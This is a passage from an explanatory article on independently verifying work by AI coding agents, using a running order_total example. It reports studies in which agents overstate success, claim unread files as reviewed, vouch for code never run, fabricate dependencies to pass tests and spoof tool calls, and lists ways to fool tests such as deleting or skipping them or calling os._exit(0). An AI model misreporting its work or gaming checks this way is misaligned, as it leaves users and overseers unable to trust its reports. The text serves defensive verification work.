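# Checking AI-written code by re-running its tests and parsing its files

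## Checking code without relying on what its author says

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands until it has completed a programming task. It then writes a short work report for the person who set the task, listing what it changed and usually which tests pass. In an independent check, a verifier other than the agent decides whether the code is right. The verifier can be a program, a second model or a person. It can do two mechanical checks without judging the agent's honesty. It can rerun the tests on the files the agent left on disk, and it can parse those files and compare the functions in them with a list that someone fixed in advance.

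### How an agent works, and why it writes a report

A language model only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns this text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, which marks the work as complete on the agent's side. Bolin notes that every turn ends with a message, even though the primary output is often the code on the user's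 machine.

The growing sequence of messages, commands and outputs is the agent's trajectory, and the harness keeps it as a log.

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions by the builder of one such program, treats the model as untrusted: its reply is "a request, not a decision". Joshi has risky commands in mind, mostly, but the idea carries over to finishing. A harness can treat "done" as a request for acceptance and run a check before granting it. The definition of a harness in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) leaves room for exactly this, since it counts when validation runs and when execution may stop among the things a harness decides. (Programmers had "test harnesses", software for running tests, long before generative AI, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out. Here the word always means the software around the model.)

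Many harnesses just pass the agent's work report on to the user. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), this report becomes the main account of what changed, both for people and for later agents. Developers hand over a task and come back to a summary instead of following each step. An agent that resumes the job in a new session has no memory of the earlier one and depends on whatever records that session left. Yet the researchers annotated 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

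### The running example

Suppose a shop needs a function that adds up an order. Before any code exists, the person who sets the task writes a contract, a machine-readable statement of the functions the code must provide. This one has a single line:

`order_total(prices, *, discount=0) -> Decimal`

A line like this is a signature. The documentation of python-forge, a library for manipulating signatures, defines a signature as a function's interface, made up of zero or more parameters and an optional return type. Schiessl explains in *Function Definition with Keyword-Only Parameters* that callers must pass every parameter to the right of the bare asterisk, which is easy to overlook, by name. So `order_total(prices, discount=d)` works, but `order_total(prices, d)` raises an error. `Decimal` is Python's type for decimal arithmetic. Programmers use it for money because it represents amounts such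 as 0.10 exactly. By default, Python's *decimal* module rounds an exact half to the even neighbour, so 2.125 becomes 2.12 at two places.

The signature specifies how to call the function but not what it computes. The task description defines the computation. The discount is a fraction taken off the total, and the function rounds to the cent once, at the end. For example, three items at 4.97 sum to 14.91, and a discount of 0.10 brings this to 13.419, so the right answer is 13.42. A function that discounts and rounds each item separately gets 4.47 three times, for a total of 13.41, which is wrong by a cent.

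The agent writes the function, writes some tests for it, and reports: "all 12 tests pass".

### What that sentence claims

A test is code that calls a function with chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected value. A test suite is a collection of tests. A test runner finds and runs the tests, then returns an exit code, which is a number that a program gives the operating system when it stops. Pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven possible values for pytest, a widely used Python test runner. Code 0 means that pytest collected tests and all of them passed, 1 means that some failed, and 5 means that it found no tests. Code 0 covers only the tests that pytest found, so if an agent deletes the only failing test out of thirteen, pytest returns 0.

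"All 12 tests pass" combines four claims: there are twelve tests, somebody ran them, the run used the files that the agent is now handing over, and every test passed. Any one of these can be false while the rest hold, and the agent can write the sentence without having run anything. Even if all four are true, they cover only the behaviour that those twelve tests exercise.

Besides inventing results, agents can make wrong claims after checks that ran and succeeded. Yang and colleagues collected several such cases from real sessions. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up against a mock client, a stand-in for the real service. The test took 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung on the user's next attempt. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place,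 so the pull request (the proposed change waiting to be merged) did not contain the work.

An agent's report can also be wrong when its work is correct. One agent in the same collection correctly created four new to-do files but reported 14 pending items when there were ten. An honest report can also describe a failure, so a verifier has to judge the code separately from the report. Finding a false statement in the report is useful, but it does not settle whether to accept the code.

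### Three kinds of evidence

The work report is the weakest evidence about the code because the agent can write anything in it. The trajectory is stronger evidence because the harness writes it while the agent works. In Joshi's design, it is an append-only log, which the harness extends but never rewrites. If that log contains the pytest command, the output "12 passed" and exit code 0, then a test run really took place.

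But the agent chose which commands to run. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent ran Biome, a tool that inspects code for errors and bad formatting, and filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line gave a count of 236 files and the words "No fixes applied", and the agent reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found any problems, and a later check found a formatting error. An auditor with full access to the log would have seen only the filtered line of output.

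The other weakness is timing, because an agent can run the tests, see them pass, and then change another function. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found that a recognisable checking command followed only 6.2–13.6% of editing turns before the next edit or the end of the run. So a log can easily contain a genuine pass for an outdated version of the file.

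The verifier can instead inspect the files itself. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing such systems, gives the example of an AI agent that books flights. The transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a verifier checking code can run the test suite itself after the agent has stopped. Anthropic cites SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repair tasks from public Python projects, as a standard example. Its graders ignore the agent's closing message and run the tests. A solution counts only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already passed.

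A verifier can also inspect a file without running it, which is called a static check. It uses a parser, a program that reads source text and builds an abstract syntax tree (AST) from it. In Python's *ast* module, each function definition becomes a node with separate fields for the name, arguments, body and return type. A checker finds the node named `order_total` and compares its parameters with the contract. If the agent left out the asterisk, the comparison fails, even if all twelve tests passed.

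### Four respects in which a check can be independent

Safety-critical software has long had rules for keeping verification independent of development. One standard, IEEE 1012, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence between those who build a system and those who verify it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts all three to agents: the verifier should not share the agent's conversation, reasoning or artifacts; the loop that runs the agent should not start, configure or stop the verifier; and the verifier should have no stake in the agent's success. The paper's first principle, "no self-certification", is that nothing the builder makes, including its tests, counts as evidence on its own.

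These rules describe the verifier as a participant in the process. Four smaller questions are easier to answer for a single check on a particular set of files.

- **Who runs it?** Whoever types the test command also picks the options, the subset of tests and the moment.
- **In which environment?** The agent's machine contains packages it installed, settings it changed and files it left lying about. Code can pass there and fail everywhere else.
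- **On which bytes?** The check has to read the exact file contents that are up for acceptance. One agent in the collection by Yang and colleagues reported production "deployed and healthy" after it pushed a fix. The healthy result was genuine, but it belonged to an older version, and the fix was not running yet.
- **Against whose expectations?** Every test contains somebody's idea of the right answer.

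A check can do well on some of these and badly on others:

| Check | Who runs it | Environment | Bytes | Whose expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs its own tests | The agent | The agent's | The files at that moment | The agent's |
| An auditor compares the work report with the log | A separate model or person | None; it reads what the log kept | The files at the time of each logged command | The agent's own claims |
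| A fresh machine runs the agent's tests | The verifier | Fresh | The files as delivered | The agent's |
| A fresh machine runs the task-setter's tests | The verifier | Fresh | The files as delivered | The task-setter's |
| A parser compares signatures with the contract | The verifier | Irrelevant; none of the agent's code runs | The files as delivered | The contract author's, for the interface only |

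The row that combines a fresh machine with the agent's tests is the most worrying because the check looks thorough. Suppose the agent misreads `discount` as a sum of money. It writes a function that subtracts 2.00 from the total when the discount is 2, and a test with prices of 10.00 and 5.00, a discount of 2 and an expected answer of 13.00. The other eleven tests are based on the same misreading. A verifier then copies the delivered files to a new machine, runs pytest itself and gets exit code 0. The runner, the environment and the bytes are all independent of the agent, but the function is still wrong.

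Sion and April describe this problem in general terms. The agent derives both the program and the tests from its interpretation of the specification. If that interpretation is wrong, the program and the tests will agree with each other but not with the specification, and rerunning the tests will not expose the error. The remedy has to come from outside the agent's reading of the task, which is why the contract should be fixed before the code exists. The contract that Sion and April propose lists falsifiable guarantees for each requirement and the evidence that would support them. A contract that contains only signatures would not catch the misread discount, because the faulty function has the right name, parameters and return type.

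Review by a second model is also only partly independent of the agent. In the independent reviews that Zhang and colleagues tested, a critic (a separate model that examines the agent's work) starts with an empty context and chooses its own checks. But it runs them in the agent's live sandbox, where whatever the agent installed or left behind is still present. Some versions also give the critic the agent's assumptions and claims as a guide, so the agent's interpretation can slightly influence the review. If the critic is the same model in a fresh context, it doesn't see the agent's reasoning, but it has the same training data and perhaps the same blind spots. Sion and April treat it as an empirical question whether separate contexts are enough or the verifier should be a different model.

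### Four views on what to do instead

None of these researchers would accept code on the work report alone, but they differ on which of four checks should replace it. The first is to audit the record, as Yang and colleagues do with a detector that compares each claim in the report with the trajectory before it. The second is to re-run the tests on the files the agent left, in a clean environment under the verifier's control. The third is to parse those files and compare their signatures with a contract written before the code. The fourth, favoured by Sion and April as well as by Zhang and colleagues, is to appoint an independent reviewer that works out its own checks from the task.

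## How often coding agents misreport their work, and whether their logs can settle it

Auditing the log is only worthwhile if agents misreport their work fairly often and the log shows where. The 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found depends on how they counted. They picked 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on public repositories and agreed to publish the logs. They looked for one complete work report in each session. They found none in 33 sessions, discarded 16 reports as outside the study's scope, and could not decide about another 16, which left 435.

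One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool output that came before it, and a second checked the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log could support. The absence of a test alone did not count against the agent. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

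Yang and colleagues present the 37% figure as a description of these 435 reports. They are right to be cautious, because the developers were early adopters, company code is missing, and sessions whose output the developer abandoned may have left no log. The definition of an unfaithful report is also wide enough to include one that miscounts a to-do list or gives a wrong theory about why an app plays no sound. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of reports with a false test result, which is probably much lower.

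### What the false claims are about

Yang and colleagues used a different sample to sort false claims into types. They started with 1,221 annotations from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which studied 20,574 sessions and recorded problems that developers had corrected in conversation. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted the error. This left 395 claims, and the logs contained enough information to classify 339 of them.

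The table groups Yang and colleagues' eleven types by what a verifier could do about them. They did not run any such checks, so the last column shows only what their definitions imply.

| What the agent got wrong | Claims | Share of 339 | Could a re-run or a parse expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome of a check | 21 | 6.2% | Yes, if the verifier repeats that check |
| Which version contains the work or result | 12 | 3.5% | Yes, if the verifier checks the version up for acceptance |
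| How much the work achieves (overstated success) | 235 | 69.3% | Only if a test or the contract covers the missing part |
| Why something happened, or how a tool behaves | 42 | 12.4% | Rarely |
| Quantities, past actions, sources, or which component changed | 40 | 11.8% | Sometimes; the files show whether an edit exists |

A claim can fall into more than one row, so the shares add up to a little over 100%. The first two rows contain at most 33 claims, just under a tenth of the total. A verifier that only repeats the agent's own checks on the right files could settle at most that many.

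This number may be too low because it includes only problems that users noticed. Users notice visible failures, but someone who reads "all 12 tests pass" has little reason to run the tests again, so a false test result could easily go unnoticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* similarly misses problems that developers worked around without mentioning them. Nobody can tell from these data how large the effect is.

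Still, overstated success is so much more common than the other types that it would probably remain the most common. In 110 of these claims, the agent had left out a required part. In 71, the code failed under a condition the agent said it handled, and in 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of a final effect.

The agent with the 225 passing tests is one of those that left something out. It was meant to update a pull request that tracked a branch in a contributor's fork (a separate copy of the repository), but it pushed to a new branch in the main repository instead. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which didn't help, and only later realized that it had the wrong repository. Re-running the tests on the agent's disk would presumably have produced 225 passes again, because the code there was fine. A verifier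 would have had to fetch the code from the pull request to see that the merge was missing.

In another case, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes, which are structures that speed up searches. Two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table's primary or foreign key already consisted of several columns, the agent's code returned before the step that ensures the indexes exist. The tests did not cover such a table with its indexes missing. Both would pass again if rerun, and a parser that compares signatures would not detect the early return.

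The shop's `order_total` can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent discounts and rounds each item separately instead of the order's total, and all twelve of its tests use single-item orders. One item at 4.97 with a discount of 0.10 comes to 4.47 by either method, so the tests pass, and the error only appears in orders with several items.

### Claims that leave no trace in the files

Some claims are about actions that don't change the files. If an agent reports that it read every module before changing one, the log can show whether it did, but running the tests or parsing the files can't.

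Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents make false claims of this kind. They wrote five file-review tasks, three on code and two on text, and planted one to four defects in each. The code tasks were a security audit, an infrastructure review and a decision on whether to release a payments service. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. All the files fitted into each model's context window, so no agent had to skip one for lack of room.

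The researchers counted a file as read if the output of the agent's tools contained at least one line found nowhere else in the task's files. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. The share of incomplete runs with either kind of misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

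Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew the review was partial.

However, the tasks were reviews, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent misreports an ordinary bug fix, but the method can be used there too. A program measured coverage by comparing the file list with the recorded tool output, and a language model only had to judge how the agent had described its review. Inspecting the finished work could not have replaced that comparison.

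### Files that the agent never ran in their final form

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked coding agents' reports on work closer to ordinary programming. They asked the coding agents to build new AI agents or improve existing ones, then froze the delivered files and tested them on hidden cases. They also compared each coding agent's final report with its trajectory, its delivered files and the feedback it had received during the task.

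The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to raise an existing agent's score. All nine of these reports claimed completion, and the researchers found no contradictions in the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These rates are lower than Yang and colleagues' 37% partly because the researchers counted only claims that the records contradicted, whereas Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the records.

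In four of the six contradicted reports on new agents, the code or execution path that the agent vouched for had never run in its final form. One agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that the final entry point of its bug-repair program produced the required reports for both practice cases, but the frozen file differed from every version it had run. An agent running GPT-5.5 described improvements from its fourth round, but the benchmark had frozen the third round, which scored higher. The frozen file was byte-for-byte identical to the one the agent had started with. The benchmark's choice of version partly caused this second mismatch, but the report would still mislead anyone who relied on it.

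A verifier that runs the tests on a frozen copy of the delivered files avoids this problem, because its result does not depend on which earlier versions the agent ran.

### The argument for auditing the record

If most false claims overstate success, and many occur even when the tests pass, then rerunning those tests seems like the wrong remedy. A defender of log audits can argue that the verifier should instead compare the agent's claims with its actions.

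Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector for this purpose. It gives the language model GPT-6 Astra a complete work report and the trajectory that led up to it, but nothing that happened later, such as the user's complaint. The model picks out the checkable claims and compares each one with the records, using the types of false claim from the earlier sample as a guide. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason.

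The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, using their own annotations as the answer key. Its precision on unfaithful claims was 90.93%, so about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Its recall, the share of all unfaithful claims that it caught, was 86.98%. These rates imply that it caught 421 of 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. That version caught 289 and raised 78 false alarms.

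FaithDetector can catch things that tests could easily miss. One agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the saved code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. A test that checked whether the second page loads could pass on that code, but the detector flagged the mismatch between the claim and the code. It also flagged an agent's claim that `npm install`, a command that installs JavaScript packages, had created a particular file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted that claim because the file had not existed before and the command had succeeded.

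An audit before delivery might also save time. Yang and colleagues traced what happened after users challenged a report in 286 cases, some of which involved more than one claim. The follow-up took a mean of 12.71 minutes and a median of 5.57 minutes of recorded response and execution time, and more than 32 minutes in a tenth of the cases. Users typically had to send three further messages. The times exclude the gaps before the user's next message, so they do not measure human work. They do include repairs, such as pushing the misplaced merge to the right repository, which the agent would have had to do even with an earlier warning.

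Other researchers want each claim to come with its evidence, so that the auditor does not have to search a long log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds a graph that links an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind them. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim includes a pointer to a place in the recorded run. A program fetches the material there and rejects the claim if the check fails.

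*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. In practice, any change to the data changes the hash. Each receipt ties together the exact words of a claim, the passage that supports it, the version of the source and all the recorded events up to the answer. For "all 12 tests pass", such a receipt would point to the pytest output and contain a hash of the log up to the agent's report. Attaching the output of an older run to that claim would then change a hash.

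The receipt scheme was tested on agents that answer questions from documents, not on coding agents. It detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap a claim, a source or a run for another. Receipts caught 99% of swapped claims, while ordinary citations with a separate log caught 18%. Checking a stored receipt took 1.31 milliseconds, while repeating the execution took 16.88 seconds.

But a valid receipt shows only that the claim and the evidence belong together, not that the evidence supports the claim. The simplest rule that Hu and colleagues tried for checking support accepts a claim if at least half of its words occur in the cited passage. It would accept "all 12 tests pass" when the output is "12 tests ran, 3 failed", because two of the claim's four words, "12" and "tests", occur in the output. The researchers expected this weakness, and the rule accepted all 16 claims that they designed to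 fool it. A better rule that looks for conflicts still had a false-acceptance rate of 7.3%.

### What the log cannot settle

Even a perfect reader cannot settle a claim from a log that lacks the necessary evidence. Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims, all from cases where the user had complained and the agent had given in, yet 56 of them (about one in seven) remained unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work. FaithDetector's scores leave out claims that the annotators could not resolve. An auditor should abstain in such cases, and *ClaimReceipt* (2026) proposes rules that specify which evidence each claim needs, so that a missing record cannot lead to a positive verdict.

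The labels used to score FaithDetector also came from people reading the logs, so its precision and recall measure how well it agrees with those readers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations and the detector may share errors. For example, if a log showed only the filtered output of a check, the annotators and the detector could miss the same problem.

For someone who has to accept or reject code, a more serious difficulty is that a faithful report can accompany bad work. In *AgentSWE*, the coding agent claimed in 23 reports to have completed a new agent, and the records contradicted 6 of those claims. Only three of all 50 deliveries scored above 50 out of 100 on the hidden cases, so at least 14 of the 17 remaining reports came with an agent that scored 50 or less. Wang and colleagues deliberately did not count a failure on hidden cases as a false claim, since an agent can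 honestly report what it tested and still deliver something that does not work. That is a fair rule for judging reports, but it means that a clean audit is weak grounds for accepting the code.

A log can also look complete when it isn't. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, the harness alone writes the record. In 19 of 28 runs of one model on an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent had refused the replies containing these calls, usually because they made several calls at once, and had recorded neither the replies nor the refusals. Refused calls don't run, so gaps like these would not hide a test failure. Across 365 unaltered records, *Hearsay* found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

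Careful reading doesn't help much in detecting altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one entry in each of 115 records, for example by turning a failing test into a passing one. The reader that best separated altered from clean records flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the clean ones. Hashes did not help when the harness itself wrote a false record, because it computed valid hashes for that record in all 28 trials. Comparing the harness's log with a second log, kept by the sandbox outside the harness, exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 clean records.

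There is no reason to think most harnesses falsify anything, but an agent might if it expects somebody to read its trajectory. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls.

Even if a log is complete and accurate, the last passing test run may have been on an older version of the file. A good auditor will see the later edit but will not know whether the new version passes. Signing the log does not change this. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the draft standard TRACE stores a hash of an agent's tool transcript but does not tie the run to the commit (the saved version of the code) that it produced.

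A harness could close part of this gap by storing a hash of the files with every test result. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) sketches such a record for hardware design, with one hash for the version the tool assessed and another for the contract. With a trustworthy record, the auditor can compare the stored hash with a hash of the files the shop received. If they match, the twelve tests passed on exactly this code, at least on the agent's machine. If they differ, somebody has to run the tests again.

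## The case for re-running the tests in a fresh environment

A verifier that runs the tests itself does not need the agent's log, even when the agent never ran the final version of a file, as in AgentSWE. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) counts a re-run of the test suite as "hard" evidence because accepting it does not require trusting the agent's internal state.

Running the code also exposes faults that a reader can miss. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a patch to astropy, a Python library for astronomy, that was meant to make two functions accept bytes as well as text. The patch did that but also left a stray piece of a function signature in another file. A language model that judged the patch without running it scored it 0.943. When the benchmark ran the tests, Python stopped with an indentation error while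 the test runner was still collecting them.

### The procedure

Re-running the tests in the agent's own folder could give false results because of something the agent changed there, so the verifier runs them in a copy.

1. The verifier stops every process that the agent left running, copies the files and computes a hash of the copy. Otherwise a background process could change a file after the tests have passed. The copy also has to be complete. Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, can ignore certain files or run scripts of its own, so the agent's settings could hide an edit. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can work like senior engineers, therefore captures the agent's changes without trusting the repository's git configuration.

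2. It restores the existing tests and their configuration from a copy that predates the agent's work. This undoes any weakening or deletion of tests. The configuration matters too, because a file named `conftest.py` can change how pytest runs every test. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the last. Their grader protects the configuration as well as the test files, and if a run alters any of them, every test counts as failed.

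3. It builds a new container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and packages. It takes the versions of all dependencies (the outside packages that the code needs) from the trusted baseline. Code that worked only because of something the agent installed or left behind will then fail.

4. It runs a command that the task-setter fixed in advance. If the agent proposed the command, it could leave out the tests that fail.

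5. It reads the test runner's own exit code and the result of each test. It needs both because the agent's code runs inside the test process and can end it early. In Python, the call `os._exit(0)` stops the process immediately with exit code 0, whether or not any test has passed. The results for individual tests would then be missing.

6. It compares the names of the tests that passed with a list of the tests it expected. This catches tests that disappeared, changed their names or never ran.

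7. It stores the verdict together with the hash of the copied files, and the harness accepts only files with that hash. Otherwise a pass for one version could let in another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when verification and publication can fail separately, a system may publish code that it never verified.

### Where the dependencies come from

A fresh container does little good if the verifier loads the agent's packages into it. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents some projects whose tests could not pass after any legitimate setup. They then ran the tests once, offline, in a fresh container with the state the agent had left. They counted any pass as cheating, because the agent could only have achieved it by fabricating a dependency. The fresh container did not prevent this, because the fabricated dependency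 was part of the state carried over.

Taking the dependencies from the baseline prevents this but can also make correct code fail. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks. The researchers provided only the packages that the developers' own fix needed, then tested 15 other patches that the benchmark had already accepted. Six failed, and all six passed once the researchers added the packages they needed. On one task, three models had each chosen a version of a library that the developers' fix did not use. Because the researchers chose tasks where this could happen, the failure rate does not show how common the problem is.

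A reasonable compromise is for the agent to declare which packages it needs and for the verifier to fetch them from the public source, so that the agent doesn't supply the files itself. *MindForge* (2026), a project that trains small models to write software, takes a similar approach to whole programs. An agent writes a build script, and the host machine reruns it in a new sandbox with nothing left over from the agent's session. The host keeps the result only if the rebuilt programs pass its behaviour checks.

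### Why a missing test cannot count as a pass

An exit code of 0 does not show that every test ran, because pytest does not treat a skipped test as a failure. An agent could mark all twelve of its tests as skipped and still get a 0.

The exit code that reaches the verifier may also come from the wrong program. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied a project called pyflow, whose instructions for agents gave `pytest tests/ifds` as a test command. In July 2026 the maintainers moved those tests to another folder without updating the instructions, so pytest could not find the folder and ran nothing. But the agents had sent its output through `tail`, which shows only the last lines of a text. By default, a shell reports the exit code of the last program in such a chain, so it reported success even though pytest had failed. In 19 of 40 runs by Claude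 Sonnet 5.5 with the outdated command, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

The agents usually recovered within a few calls because the output mentioned that no tests had run. A verifier that checked only for a 0 would have accepted the code, even though the pyflow maintainers, not the agent, had chosen the command.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, guard against a run with no tests by making pytest list the tests it can find before it runs any. If the list is empty, the agent's work fails. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) treats an environment as ready only if there is a results file with at least one test case.

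These checks catch a run with no tests, but they would not detect one missing test out of twelve. Cuadron and Gupta's grader is stricter. It looks up every expected test by name and accepts only the literal result "passed". A test therefore counts as a failure if the agent skipped, deleted or renamed it, or if it stops with an error.

This rule would reject good code if the list contained tests that cannot run in the verifier's environment, such as a Windows test on a Linux machine. Cuadron and Gupta avoid this by releasing a chain of requests only if the developers' own code passes every hidden test in the same environment. To make its list, a company could similarly run its existing tests on the old code and have someone decide what to do about each one that doesn't pass.

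Sometimes the tests don't finish because the verifier's own machine crashes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) counts a sandbox crash as a failure, while *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) records such cases separately and leaves them out of its failure categories. Either can work for an average over many tasks. For a single piece of code, the verifier should report that it has no verdict and try again. A crash is no reason to accept the code; Zhang and colleagues tell their reviewing agents that "a check that didn't run proves nothing". But if the verifier reported a failure, the agent might start repairing a bug that doesn't exist.

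The verifier can make the same mistake in its own code. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that one agent wrote a loop to compare two sets of files but got the file names wrong, so the loop compared nothing and found no differences. The best protection is to test the verifier on work it should reject. Cuadron and Gupta gave their grader 20 deliberate attacks, including edited and renamed tests, and five unusual but legitimate submissions. It rejected all the attacks and accepted all five legitimate submissions.

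### When the tests load a different copy of the code

A test can pass without loading the file that the agent edited. If the tests begin with `from shop import order_total`, Python searches a list of folders for a package called `shop` and uses the first one it finds.

Setting up the container with `pip install .` puts a copy of the package in Python's folder for installed packages. The agent's edits to the project folder don't change that copy. The tests may load either version, depending on details that are easy to overlook. For example, `python -m pytest` adds the current folder to Python's import search path, but plain `pytest` does not always do so.

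If the agent has added a new function, the old copy lacks it, so the tests fail and somebody investigates. But if the agent has only reorganised existing code, the old copy passes all the old tests, and the verifier accepts changes it never ran.

Developers often avoid the problem with an editable install, which points Python to the project folder instead of copying it. But the install usually records the folder's full path, so if the verifier puts the delivered files somewhere else, Python may keep loading the old ones. Some projects need no installation. According to *TokenEconomizer* (2026), tests of the mathematics library sympy use the source folder directly, so edits take effect immediately.

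Python also keeps compiled versions of modules to save time. By default, it checks the source file's modification time and size to decide whether a compiled version is out of date. An edit that changes neither is rare, but it would cause Python to run the old code.

A verifier can easily rule out all of this by deleting the compiled files, installing the package afresh from the delivered source, and checking `shop.__file__`, the path from which Python loaded the module.

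### Some tests must fail first

Even when a test runs on the right file, a pass may not show that the agent fixed anything, because the test may have passed before the agent started. SWE-bench, published in 2023, dealt with this by sorting its tests into two groups, fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. As Ding and colleagues describe the rule, tests in the first group failed on the original code and must pass after the change, and tests in the second passed on the original code and must still pass. Passing the first group shows that the agent fixed something, and passing the second shows that it didn't break anything else the tests cover.

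Hua (2026), in *Beyond the Agent Harness*, gives a small example from a medical form. The faulty version had passed all ten of its old tests. The repaired version came with twelve new tests and passed them all. When Hua ran the new tests on the faulty version, two failed, both on the handling of Unicode characters, so only those two were evidence of the repair. Without that run, "12 of 12 passed" would have looked like much stronger evidence than it was.

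The earlier failure also has to happen for the right reason. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* copies in tests from a later version of each project, which should fail because the behaviour they test does not exist yet. But a missing package would also make them fail, and installing it would then make them pass without any change to the code. The benchmark therefore treats a missing package as a fault in the environment that has to be fixed first. In *CLI-Gym* (2026), by contrast, the task is to repair a broken environment. An agent first damages a working setup on purpose, and if the test command then cannot run, every selected test goes on the fail-to-pass list.

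The verifier learns very little from the rule when the code is new. Before the agent writes `order_total`, any test of it fails because there is nothing to import, even a useless test that only checks whether the function returns a `Decimal`. The rule is much more informative for bug fixes, because the function already exists and only the faulty behaviour should make a test fail.

Current benchmarks still apply the rule, some with additions. According to *RRSI* (2026), SWE-bench Verified checks both groups of tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, checks only whether each task's hidden tests pass after the agent has stopped.

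Yang, Yu and Desell keep the new tests out of the project until the agent has finished. Their harness then discards any edits the agent made to files the tests will replace and deletes any new files in the way. If it still can't add the tests, it records a failure.

Cuadron and Gupta had to adapt the rule to chains of requests, because the "original" code for the tenth request is whatever the agent left after the ninth. For each request, their grader runs the same tests before and after the agent's changes. A test that passed before and fails after counts as a regression. If the agent missed a requirement earlier, it still has to make the test for that requirement pass.

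They also had to make exceptions, because developers change their minds. By the end of a chain, the developers' later changes had overridden 24.5% of the fail-to-pass tests from earlier requests, and the grader no longer requires them to pass. Similarly, if the shop later decides to round each item separately, the task-setter has to remove the old test that expects 13.42 from the list, or the verifier will reject correct code.

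This kind of checking can improve the finished work. The ten agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested completed an average of 51% of the chains without being told about failures. When they were told "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair it, the average rose to 59%. Gains ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models. But the share of chains with a broken test at some stage also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, so the verifier has to run everything again after a repair. The tests came from the projects' developers and the agents never saw them, so re-running only the agent's own tests can't be expected to bring the same benefit.

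### The shop's twelve tests

The shop's contract specifies one function. Suppose the task-setter also names twelve tests for the agent to write. The agent reports "all 12 tests pass", which was true at one point.

The agent saved eleven of the tests in `tests/test_totals.py`. The twelfth, `test_rounds_once`, checks that the three-item order comes to 13.42. The agent ran it by typing the code straight into Python and never saved it to a file.

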